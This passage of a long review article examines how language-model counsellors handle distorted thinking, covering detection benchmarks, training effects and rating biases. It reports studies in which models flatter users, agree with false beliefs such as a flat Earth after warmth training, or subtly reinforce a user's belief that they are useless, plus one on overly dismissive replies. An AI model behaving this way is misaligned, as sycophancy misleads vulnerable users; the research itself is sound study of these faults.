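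This supports the third view less strongly than it first appears. The researchers fixed the clients' lines in advance, so they chose not to report numerical scores on the Cognitive Therapy Scale. The 27 simulated sessions also appear to be the same ones Iftikhar and colleagues used in their study of ethical violations, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. The coldness was also partly a design choice, because the peer counsellors who wrote GPT-4's instructions considered giving it a persona and decided not to.

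### Other schools of therapy

Many of the rubrics come from CBT, so a counsellor from another school could do good work and still score badly on them. In *EFT-CoT*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model for emotion-focused therapy, in which people first fully experience a painful feeling so that it can change. They argue that correcting an overwhelmed person's thoughts can seem preachy.

In their example, a person with chest pain and numb hands feels about to collapse like "a pile of mud". The CBT-style reply calls this catastrophizing and prescribes a grounding exercise. The emotion-focused reply says it may be okay to be a pile of mud for a moment, because the body is exhausted. Under the Zhong rubric, the emotion-focused reply would probably get a 3 for Cognitive Awareness, the score for empathy alone, although an emotion-focused therapist might consider it exactly right.

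The illustration is unfair to CBT. A competent CBT therapist is unlikely to treat a metaphor for exhaustion as a false prediction, and the Zhong rubric also penalises jargon. Neither reply asks about the chest pain, which may need a doctor. But Du and colleagues have a reasonable point about the scale, since a low score for cognitive work can mean that the counsellor was doing a different kind of therapy. This doesn't excuse the reply that told the employee that colleagues saw them as useless, because emotion-focused therapy doesn't treat guesses about other people as facts either.

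The same problem can lower human therapists' scores. *Mind Companion* (2026) describes a system for acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which teaches people to make room for difficult thoughts instead of disputing them. Eleven experts compared GPT-5.2's replies with a human therapist's in ten exchanges and rated the model higher on every quality. They judged its replies consistent with ACT 90% of the time, compared with 38% for the therapist. The low figure may only mean that the therapist was doing something other than ACT in those excerpts. Also, only four of the eleven experts said they knew ACT well.

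### The same model in different settings

How researchers set up a conversation can also change what a model does. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) sorts what therapists do in each turn into ten "moves", such as asking for information, reflecting the client's experience, challenging an assumption or teaching a skill. It compares human therapists with three fairly recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.6 Terra and GLM 5.2.

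When the models wrote the next turn in transcripts of human sessions, they asked for information much more often than the therapists did, and often kept probing after the client had said enough to move on. When GPT 5.6 Terra led a whole session with a simulated client, it asked for information about half as often and reflected or validated about three times as often. The model seems to ask too many questions when it continues a human therapist's session, but its own sessions look more like the comforting style that critics describe.

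The models also continued a skills exercise if the human therapist had begun one, but they rarely started one. Giving them the ten moves as tools to choose from before each reply roughly halved their average difference from the human pattern, so some of the difference depends on the setup rather than the models' abilities.

These results are almost the opposite of what Scholich and colleagues found in chatbots from May 2024, which asked for detail only half as often as therapists. Newer models may ask more. But Baldo and colleagues gave their models a therapist's instructions, developed with clinicians, whereas Scholich and colleagues tested general-purpose and companion chatbots. More questions also do not necessarily mean more cognitive work. Baldo and colleagues count a question that tests a belief as a challenge, and their psychologists agreed poorly on which turns were challenges (0.34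 on a measure similar to kappa). Their study is therefore not enough to tell whether newer models challenge beliefs less than therapists do. They also describe what the models do without judging whether the models do it well.

The way a person writes also affects the reply. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models from eight developers 19 cases, each written in the voice of a clinician, a relative and the person affected. Many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation and gave everyone else simpler, more hedged advice. A researcher who writes test messages in clinical language may therefore see more expertise than a distressed person would. The audit examined which treatments the models recommended, so it does not show how warm the replies were or whether they addressed distorted thoughts.

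### Models in use in late 2026

Most of the evidence for and against a general gap comes from old or small models. Zhong and colleagues tested small or fast models, Bedi and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and *Therapy as an NLP Task* used GPT-4 for its simulated sessions. The strongest model in the Badawi ratings was GPT-4o, from 2024. The gap in current models may be larger or smaller than these results suggest.

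As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published separate ratings of warmth and cognitive work for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or their successors. The closest evidence comes from Baldo and colleagues and from Lee and colleagues' study of ruptures, both on models from earlier in the year.

Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, but their mental health tests mostly concern safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes evaluations on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model avoids breaking the company's safety policies in areas including self-harm and, for users under 18, emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 also included mental health tests with simulated users.

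These tests address serious risks, but a reply can pass them without examining the user's thinking at all. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of mental health and emotional reliance, for example, a language model checked replies only for content that the company's policies disallow. The sympathetic reply that encouraged the employee to resign would probably have passed.

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning ones that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A less sycophantic model should be less likely to agree with the employee that everyone at the office despises them. But if it dismisses the fear instead of asking what the manager said, its reply is less warm and does no more to examine the distorted thinking.

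## Whether models miss the distortion or see it and leave it alone

A chatbot that only sympathises with the employee who had the harsh manager may be unable to recognise the jump from one remark to "everyone thinks I'm useless", or it may be able to recognise the jump but not address it. The reply is the same in both cases, but the two problems need different fixes, because better recognition won't help a model that already recognises the distortion.

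### How to tell the failures apart

The most direct test is to give a model the same message in two separate conversations, asking it to list any distortions in one and to reply as a counsellor, with no hint of what to look for, in the other. If the counselling reply is purely sympathetic, a correct list suggests that the model recognised the distortion but left it alone, while an incorrect list suggests that the model missed it. The test should also include some undistorted messages, because otherwise a model that reports distortions everywhere would appear to be good at recognising them.

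Researchers can also tell the model what the distorted thought is and then ask for a reply. If the reply still offers only sympathy, something other than a failure to recognise the distortion is keeping the model from addressing it.

Neither test shows what happens inside a model as it writes. A model that labels a message correctly when asked may never do that analysis otherwise, so "seeing" a distortion means only that the model can find it on request.

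### What models find when asked directly

In June 2023, two therapists from Britain's National Health Service each wrote ten thoughts in a patient's words, one for each of ten distortions. Hodson and Williamson (2024) report in *Can Large Language Models Replace Therapists?* that ChatGPT-4 named the intended distortion for 15 of the 20 thoughts and Google's Bard for 10. Some of the Bard answers marked wrong were reasonable descriptions under names that were not on the list. When the models tried to reframe the thoughts, the therapists accepted 16 of ChatGPT-4's attempts and 19 of Bard's. Bard therefore did better at reframing despite naming fewer distortions correctly, although one therapist complained that some reframings improved the thought while missing the point. Both models are now obsolete, and thoughts written to illustrate a distortion are easier to label than ordinary messages.

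*CBT-BENCH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used harder material. CBT experts took 146 situations and thoughts from online mental health posts, sometimes filling in missing details, and labelled up to three distortions in each. Six models then labelled the same texts. Their F1 scores ranged from 40.1 to 45.3 out of 100, with the smallest model, Mistral 7B, scoring highest. Two other experts who labelled the texts afresh scored only 49.1. GPT-4o had higher average precision (the share of its labels that were right) and recall (the share of the correct labels it found) than those experts, but its F1 was lower, at 43.9, because it did well on some distortions and badly on others. All six models had trouble with overgeneralization, magnification and mental filter (dwelling only on the negative).

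The models did far better on 220 multiple-choice questions about CBT, where GPT-4o scored 94.1% and human experts 90.7%. Answering questions about the theory is evidently much easier for them than finding a distortion in someone's account of their life.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether models could detect distortions, using 405 of their Chinese counselling conversations. The table shows their results beside the human ratings for Bias Guidance, which measures how well a reply helps the person correct the distortion.

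| Model | Detection (macro-F1) | Bias Guidance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.580 | 1.94 |
| Grok-4-fast | 0.547 | 2.75 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.513 | 2.36 |
| EmoLLM | 0.470 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.462 | 2.09 |
| PsycoLLM | 0.418 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.411 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.385 | 1.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.372 | 2.52 |
| PsyDTLLM (Qwen version) | 0.340 | 1.98 |
| Xinjing | 0.301 | 1.95 |
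| PsyDTLLM (Llama version) | 0.283 | 1.83 |
| CPsyCounX | 0.278 | 2.26 |
| MindChat | 0.261 | 1.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.214 | 2.38 |

The seven counselling models averaged 0.34 for detection, and the eight general-purpose models averaged 0.44. All fifteen also failed to flag many of the high-risk messages, with the share missed ranging from 39% for EmoLLM to 98% for Mistral-7B.

*CBT-LLM* (2024), which describes a Chinese model for answering mental health questions, reports a different result. On 500 samples labelled by psychotherapists, its labelling prompt achieved a recall of 0.93 but an accuracy of only 0.69. The prompt seems to have missed few distortions, but it may have reported some that the therapists did not. Results may also change with the kind of text. *Signs of Struggle* (2025) compared prompting with two kinds of training and found that none of the three carried over well from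 one style of language to another.

### The ceiling set by the labels

A low detection score can mean that the model is wrong or that the labels are unreliable. Many studies use a public collection of questions to therapists that Shreevastava and Foltz labelled in 2021. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) reports that two annotators both labelled about a third of this collection and agreed only 33.7% of the time, so a model that matched one annotator perfectly would usually be wrong according to the other.

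Some of the disagreement comes from overlapping categories. The employee's message contains both overgeneralization and mind reading, but many datasets allow only one label per text, so one of two correct answers counts as an error. Sage and colleagues criticise this practice because distortions often occur together. Kolonin and Arinicheva (2025), in *Interpretable recognition of cognitive distortions in natural language texts*, found a dataset in which the sentence "I couldn't handle the workload, I'm bad at my job" appears twice, with the label "overgeneralization" in one place and "labeling" in the other, so no model could get both right.

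Models are much better at detecting whether a text contains any distortion than at naming the type. Kolonin and Arinicheva cite F1 scores of 0.79 for detection and 0.30 for naming the type on the Shreevastava and Foltz collection. Detection may matter more for counselling, because asking the employee what the manager actually said is a good response whether the model would label the thought overgeneralization or mind reading.

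More consistent labels are not necessarily more accurate. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label each text repeatedly. At GPT-4's most consistent setting, its labels agreed well across runs (a kappa of 0.78). But for one text, in which a mother described a five-year-old daughter who heard voices at school, GPT-4 labelled the distortion as personalization in 19 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o found no distortion in 18 of 20. Human experts who compared the models' labels with the original ones showed no clear preference and often disagreed among themselves.

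On the CBT-Bench texts, GPT-4o scored about nine-tenths as high as experts did, so most of its apparent failure may be disagreement over labels. The labels in the Zhong study are better, because the experts agreed fairly well and the researchers removed samples that had no consensus. Zhong and colleagues also trained their own model on these labels, and it scored 0.64. This suggests the fifteen existing models had room to improve, though the trained model may partly have learned this team's way of applying the categories.

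### Evidence that models leave distortions alone

Existing models do miss distortions, but the Zhong results suggest that this is only part of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the best of the fifteen models at detection but among the worst at guidance, while Mistral-7B was the worst at detection but gave better guidance than twelve of the others. Across all fifteen, detection correlates at only 0.22 with guidance and 0.31 with Cognitive Awareness, and neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero in so small a sample.

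These are averages for each model, so they don't show whether a model gave better replies to the messages it had labelled correctly. Zhong and colleagues provide more direct evidence from their own model, CoPoLLM. They trained it on the experts' labels and on replies that GPT-4o had written to address the distortions. Then they removed parts of the training and used GPT-4o to score the results.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Detection (F1) | Bias Guidance | Empathy |
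|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.41 | 1.95 | 3.24 |
| Full training | 0.64 | 2.78 | 4.18 |
| Without training on replies | 0.64 | 2.08 | 4.03 |
| Without training on labels | 0.42 | 2.54 | 4.26 |
| Without the newly written replies | 0.48 | 1.78 | 3.92 |

The version without training on replies detected distortions as well as the full version did, but its guidance was little better than before training. The version without training on labels detected them no better than the original model, yet kept most of the improvement in guidance. In this model, learning to recognise distortions was therefore largely separate from learning to respond to them.

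The comparisons with the untrained model are harder to interpret because empathy rose sharply even in the version without training on replies, so something else must have changed too. GPT-4o may also favour models that imitate its own replies.

*Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing how a model responds when it is given the distorted thought. GPT-4o-mini broke each message from a simulated client into the trigger, the automatic thought, the emotion and the behaviour. For one client, the automatic thought it extracted was "I'm a burden on other people". A counsellor model received this breakdown and drafted three replies. One validated the feeling, one asked a Socratic question and one offered another perspective. The counsellor model then scored its own drafts and sent the one it rated highest.

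All three counsellor models still favoured validation. The whole procedure moved replies away from each model's usual behaviour by only 1.2% to 1.3% on the researchers' own measure. The models already had the distorted thought and a suitable question available, so missing the thought cannot explain the result. But the study used only 14 cases and fairly small open models, and validation is sometimes the right response.

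Sinha and colleagues excluded a fourth model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, from the main evaluation because the gap between its knowledge and its practice was so wide. It scored 96% on the CBT-Bench exam questions but used validation 66.7% of the time and Socratic questioning only 7.4% of the time.

### How much instructions change

Models challenge beliefs more readily when asked to. *Cactus* (2024), a project on generating CBT conversations, had GPT-4o choose a CBT technique for each of 150 distorted thoughts. It picked questioning the evidence in almost half the cases, and its choices varied less than those of human experts. In the CBT-Bench exercises, GPT-4o was told to act as a professional CBT therapist, and its main fault was challenging clients too much. It corrected what they said and used clinical jargon. Expert raters preferred textbook replies to GPT-4o's by an average of 0.32 points on a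 scale from −2 to 2.

*FIGS* (2026), the most recent evidence, tests sycophancy over several turns of conversation in eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Under an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Under a system prompt to prioritise accuracy, all eight became less sycophantic. This prompt contained no information about the user's situation, so the models must already have been able to write a less agreeable reply.

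That does not prove the models had identified what was wrong with the user's belief. A model could also score better by disagreeing more with everyone, and there are signs of this. Under the accuracy prompt, seven of the eight models failed more often to give users appropriate validation, and about half of these new failures were severe. Another limitation is that *FIGS* tests sycophancy in general rather than replies to distorted thoughts.

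Models probably miss some distorted thinking and notice but leave alone other cases, and the second failure is probably the larger one in capable models. Three features of how developers train models could explain this.

### Learning from counsellors who let the thought pass

Developers often build counselling models by fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on a narrower set of examples. The model is given part of a conversation and learns to produce the counsellor's actual next reply. If the employee's counsellor answered "That must have hurt", a question about what the manager said counts as an error, however good it is, because the counsellor didn't ask it. After thousands of such examples, the model becomes more likely to sympathise and move on.

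Zhong and colleagues base their criticism of the counsellors in existing collections on their own reading of the data, and they do not report how often those counsellors leave a distortion unchallenged.

The last row of the table tests the next step, at least indirectly. In that version, CoPoLLM was trained without the replies GPT-4o had written, apparently using the original counsellors' replies instead. As the explanation predicts, its guidance score fell from 2.78 to 1.78, the lowest of any version and slightly below the untrained model's, while its empathy score stayed fairly high at 3.92.

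Results for two existing counselling models are more mixed. The Qwen version of PsyDTLLM scored lower than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on detection (0.34 against 0.37) and on guidance (1.98 against 2.52). The Llama version also scored lower than Llama 3.1 8B on detection, but slightly higher on guidance (1.83 against 1.71). Zhong and colleagues are inconsistent about which versions PsyDTLLM was built on, so these may not be exact before-and-after comparisons.

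Imitation of counsellors cannot be the whole explanation, because general-purpose chatbots are trained on a much wider range of text and also often fail to challenge distortions.

### Learning from what people prefer

Developers also train general-purpose models on people's preferences. Raters choose between pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores more highly. If raters choose the reply that supported the employee's plan to resign even slightly more often than the one that asked what the manager said, training will push the chatbot towards agreement, although nobody intended this.

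Researchers have tested parts of this account. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, cite earlier findings that training on preferences can make a model seem more helpful while making it less accurate. They suggest that raters may unintentionally reward warmth over correctness, but they did not test this in their own experiments. They also mention that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o "personality" update over concerns about sycophancy. That episode fits the explanation, but it was not a controlled comparison.

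Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward centred on empathy (*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*). The model became more empathetic, but also worse at recalling facts, less honest about its own beliefs and slightly more sycophantic. This was one training run on one small model, and the reward was an automated empathy score rather than people's choices.

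It is still an inference that raters prefer replies that endorse distorted beliefs, and that this preference is why chatbots leave such beliefs alone.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth training alone makes a model less accurate. They told GPT-4o to make the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version. The tests covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

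The warm models made more mistakes on every test. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. Overall, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 points.

The researchers then added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one illustration, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model explains that it is a sphere, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

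After warmth training, the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a fall in general knowledge for Llama 8B, so they had not simply become less capable. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Asking models to be warm through a system prompt had a similar effect to warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

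Shi and colleagues argue that the experiment lacked an important control: Ibrahim and colleagues never trained a model on the unrewritten replies. Shi and colleagues did so with three small models and a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source. They also built a second set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. Every reply was warm in one version, while in another the tone depended on the subject, so that medical answers were professional and replies to users seeking agreement were firm.

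The table gives their results for honesty, which here means that a model under pressure does not contradict what it says when asked neutrally. This is close to measuring whether a model recognises an error but does not mention it.

| Model | Before training | Original replies | Same replies, made warm | Closer to tests, all warm | Closer to tests, tone varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
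| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Training on the original replies reduced honesty in two of the three models, and training on warm versions of those replies reduced it less. Shi and colleagues found similar losses on other tests and conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not warmth.

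Their own results don't support so strong a conclusion. With the training examples that resembled the tests, the all-warm version reduced honesty in all three models and always did worse than the version with varied tone. The experiment is also a weak test of sycophancy, because before any training the models avoided siding with the user only about 4% to 6% of the time, which left almost no room for warmth to make them worse. The models were all small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had also seen some general loss of ability in models of that size.

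The two teams also disagree about emotional users. Shi and colleagues put questions into sad, angry, happy or desperate messages and found that honesty rose in all six models they tested this way. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sadness widened the gap between warm and original models.

The experiments show that warmth training can make a model agree with false beliefs it would otherwise correct. They don't show that warmth always has this effect, or that it explains most of the errors in every set-up. Both teams relied mainly on questions with known answers, which a thought like "everyone at the office thinks I'm useless" doesn't have. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice, which is closer to counselling. Applying the result to distorted thoughts is reasonable but still an extrapolation.

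### Answering before asking

A Socratic question, such as "What exactly did your manager say?", becomes useful only once the employee has answered it. Anyone who judges each reply on its own will see a question that solves nothing next to a reply that offers comfort and a plan. If developers train models mostly on such judgements, the models will learn to give a complete answer straight away.

Sinha and colleagues give an example of this habit. A user describes being a burden on others, and GPT-5.3 replies that this "just means you've learned to protect others" and offers to break the problem down. Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health, instead asks what makes the user feel certain. This is only one message, but it fits Scholich and colleagues' finding that chatbots from 2024 asked for detail half as often as therapists did.

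This is the least tested of the three explanations. The studies describe how often models ask questions, but they do not compare two otherwise identical models, one trained on single replies and the other on whole conversations. A developer's instructions can also change how much a model asks, as in the Baldo study, where the newer models asked for information more often than therapists did.

Asking more questions would not be enough on its own. *Steering the Compass* (2026), which describes a method for keeping model counsellors to a CBT strategy, includes cases where a model without an explicit strategy kept returning to events and feelings the client had already described. It had enough information to help the client see how the thought, the feeling and the behaviour reinforced one another, but continued to collect more.

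## Whether fluent, warm wording raises ratings of therapeutic quality

Suppose two counsellors both ask the employee with the harsh manager what the manager actually said. One types a blunt, misspelt question, and the other asks it in a graceful paragraph that begins with sympathy. If raters give the second counsellor higher marks for testing the employee's belief, they are mistaking good writing for clinical skill.

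Critics of language-model counselling often suspect that fluent, warm wording raises a reply's score even when the clinical content stays the same. This would be a version of the halo effect that Young and Beck warned about. A direct test of this causal claim would be to write several versions of one reply that differ only in wording and show each version to a different random group of raters. Most studies instead compare a chatbot's reply with a person's. These replies also differ in length, information and advice, so a higher score for the chatbot is consistent with the claim but doesn't show that the wording caused it.

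The effect of polished wording on ratings is easier to isolate than the effect of warmth. Correcting the spelling of a question does not change its clinical content, but adding "I can see why you'd want to walk out" does, because validation is part of a therapist's job. A rater who then gives a higher mark for overall quality may be right to do so. The mark for cognitive work is a better test of whether warmth inflates ratings, since sympathy alone should not raise it.

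### Physicians and ChatGPT on a public forum

The best-known comparison, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 195 medical questions that verified physicians had answered on a public Reddit forum. Three health professionals compared each pair of replies without knowing who wrote which, and they preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of their evaluations. On 5-point scales, ChatGPT averaged 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, while the physicians averaged 3.26 and 2.15.

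ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have mistaken length for empathy, and in July 2026 the news site Quartz went further, attributing the chatbot's advantage to length. The evidence for that is incomplete. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4% when Ayers and colleagues looked only at physicians' replies of above-median length, and to 62.0% when they looked only at the longest quarter. This suggests that length, or something that goes with it, matters. But the longest quarter began at only about 62 words, so many of those replies were probably still much shorter than ChatGPT's, and the check cannot show what would happen at equal length. Longer replies may also contain more useful information, which would be a good reason to prefer them.

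One pair of replies answered someone who had hit their head on a metal bar while running and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs and told the person to go to an emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. ChatGPT gave a similar list, with explanations and advice about rest. The three raters scored the quality of the physician's information slightly higher (4.67 against 4.33) and ChatGPT's empathy much higher (4.67 against 2.33), and all of them preferred ChatGPT's reply. ChatGPT's manner seems to have influenced their overall choice more than the information did, but it did not lift ChatGPT's quality score above the physician's.

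Quality and empathy scores correlated at 0.59 across the physicians' replies but at only 0.32 across ChatGPT's, where differences in empathy scores account for about a tenth of the variation in quality scores. These raters did not simply give warm replies high marks for everything, though some halo effect is possible. They were also co-authors of the study, which could have biased their judgements in other ways.

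Later researchers have mostly repeated this kind of comparison. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies and pooled the empathy ratings from four of them. Language models scored about one standard deviation higher than physicians. None of the ten studies was a randomised trial, and the pooled figure still doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of content.

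### Couple therapists against ChatGPT

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, set up a similar contest closer to counselling. Thirteen experts, most with a background in couple therapy, wrote replies to short scenarios, knowing they were competing with ChatGPT. The researchers then picked the best human reply and the best ChatGPT reply to each of 18 scenarios by vote. For each scenario, 830 American adults saw one of these two replies at random and rated it on five statements, such as whether it was caring and whether a good therapist would say it.

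ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.72 and the therapists' 26.12, on a total that runs from 5 to 35. The difference is about a third of a point on each 7-point item, though Hatch and colleagues describe it as large, with an effect size of 1.63.

ChatGPT's replies were nearly twice as long and more positive in tone. Its instructions also defined five qualities much like the ones participants would rate, so some of its advantage may come from those instructions. Hatch and colleagues tested whether length and word choice could explain the advantage, but they used a computer program's scores rather than the participants' ratings. After they adjusted for length and parts of speech, the scores no longer showed a reliable difference in how connecting or empathetic the replies were. However, with only 36 replies, the estimates were too imprecise to show that the difference had gone away.

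### Changing the stated author and leaving the text alone

Participants in the couple-therapy study also guessed who had written each reply. They rated replies 29.46 on average when they guessed a therapist and 23.78 when they guessed ChatGPT. This difference was more than three times the gap between actual therapist replies and actual ChatGPT replies. Prejudice against AI could explain it, but some participants may have guessed ChatGPT because they already disliked the reply.

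Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, avoided that problem by telling participants who had written the reply, sometimes falsely. They took 65 of the Reddit questions from the Ayers study and had 1,454 online participants each read one question and one reply as if they were the patient.

| Reply really written by | Stated author | Empathy (1–5) | Quality (1–5) | Trust (1–5) |
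|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |

Naming a physician as the author raised the quality rating by 0.12 to 0.25 points without any change to the text. Quality ratings can therefore change while the content stays the same, which is part of what must be true if fluent, warm wording raises them. But this result does not test the effect of wording. The difference in quality ratings between the texts themselves was also several times larger, at 0.84 to 0.97 points.

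The comparison between replies labelled as a physician's and those labelled as a chatbot's has a flaw. Ruben and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to recall the label correctly, which left 978 people in the physician group and only 476 in the chatbot group. If people in the chatbot group failed this check more often, the remaining groups may no longer be strictly comparable.

The same team asked trained coders to look for specific features in the replies. The chatbot's replies contained more validation, reassurance and collaborative language, and seemed far less rushed. They also contained more biomedical information and more encouragement to seek follow-up care. Because these replies had both better wording and fuller content, participants could have been responding to either.

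In four experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, described in the Richter review, participants rated AI-written messages of support as more compassionate than those of expert counsellors, even when they knew which were AI-written. The ratings measured only compassion, not whether the messages addressed distorted thinking.

### When longer replies did no better

Longer replies do not always get higher ratings. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* compared clinicians' replies, which averaged about 250 characters, with AI replies, which averaged about 1,470. Satisfaction was higher with the AI's replies (3.96 against 3.05). It rose with length among the clinicians' replies but had no significant relationship with length among the AI's. A plausible reading is that people prefer an ordinary reply to a curt one, but making an already long reply longer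 adds little.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to real questions about medication. ChatGPT's answers were again longer, with a median of 186 words against 77, but raters judged their quality to be markedly lower. This is good evidence that fluent wording is not always enough to earn higher ratings when the subject is technical. However, the raters recognised ChatGPT's answers almost every time, so prejudice against AI may also have lowered the scores.

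A newer comparison also suggests that chatbots' higher ratings than clinicians do not depend on warmth. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors scored replies to health questions from Reddit in ten areas. Empathy was one of GPT-5's three weaker areas, yet assessors gave the physicians' replies significantly more negative ratings than the AI replies in every area except the use of references. This fits the CounselBench result described earlier, in which Gemini was no warmer than the therapists but was rated higher overall.

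Researchers could control for length quite easily. For *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the clinician had. But they were studying whether people could tell ChatGPT's replies from the clinician's and how much people trusted chatbots, so they did not measure whether matching the length changed ratings of quality.

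### Lay people and professionals reading the same replies

A person seeking help is usually less able than a clinician to judge the content of a reply. If wording sways people most when they can't check the content, lay raters should rate fluent but faulty replies higher than clinicians do.

*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, which used 100 real questions from a German medical website, offers the clearest sign that fluent, warm wording raises ratings. According to Richter and colleagues, physicians gave lower marks to a small number of ChatGPT's answers that they judged potentially harmful, but patients could not tell which answers these were and rated them highly. Wording may be the reason, though patients would also miss a medical error in a plainly written answer. Overall, the physicians scored ChatGPT above the human experts for correctness and found fewer harmful suggestions in its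 answers, so they were not hostile to it in general.

Ruben and colleagues mention a smaller study with a similar pattern. Seventeen rheumatology patients rated a chatbot's and a physician's answers about equally, while four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's answers lower for comprehensiveness, readability and overall preference. Four specialists are too few to support a firm conclusion.

In counselling, lay people and professionals have sometimes agreed. Wang and colleagues also surveyed 150 users, who, like the therapists in the study, favoured the language models' answers. Both groups still preferred to get support from a human therapist. None of the ratings covered distorted thoughts, so the therapists had little chance to use the knowledge that users lack.

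AI-written text does not always impress health professionals. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals read explanations of end-of-life care. They gave a high empathy score to 42.1% of those written by AI alone, 43.0% of those written by a physician alone, and 85.2% of those drafted by AI and revised by a physician. The physicians may have improved the tone, the content or both, so this result does not show the effect of wording alone.

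### Testing a judge with matched wording

Researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores replies in place of a person. A judge that gives higher scores to polished wording could do more damage than a single careless human rater, because developers may use its scores to compare thousands of replies or to train the next model.

In *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what they call implicit sycophancy, in which a reply sounds supportive while reinforcing the user's distorted belief. In one example, a repeatedly exhausted user has begun to think "I'm just a useless person". The assistant gently suggests that the user may be "limited" and should stop entering situations that "prove it over and over". This reply softens the user's harsh label and recommends avoiding anything that might disprove it.

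To test whether a judge could detect such replies, Han and colleagues paired each of 500 user messages with three replies. One subtly reinforced the distorted belief, one only acknowledged the distress, and one empathized while encouraging the user to test the belief or consider alternatives. The three kinds of reply each averaged 62 tokens in three sentences, were equally supportive on the surface and shared certain key phrases, so a judge had to tell them apart by how they treated the belief.

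The researchers set aside 306 of the 1,500 replies for the final test, in which each method classified replies as harmful or not.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Language model with a scoring rubric | 0.345 |
| Information about the source only, without the text | 0.400 |
| Surface style, such as length and punctuation | 0.483 |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 0.503 |
| Similarity in meaning to labelled examples | 0.601 |
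| Han and colleagues' own method | 0.649 |

Their method also uses a language model, but only to rate how negative and agitated the user seems at each point and how strongly each of ten distortions is present. A simple statistical formula then compares the user's state before and after the reply. Asking for these details separately may bring out information that a single overall verdict leaves out, much as counsellor models can name a distortion when asked but not address it in a reply.

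The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge, though, because Han and colleagues fitted their formula to labelled examples from the same benchmark, while the judge had only a rubric. That fitting could explain a large part of the difference. Even the best method was far from reliable, and it beat the one based on similarity in meaning by only 0.049.

### What a score of 0.345 means

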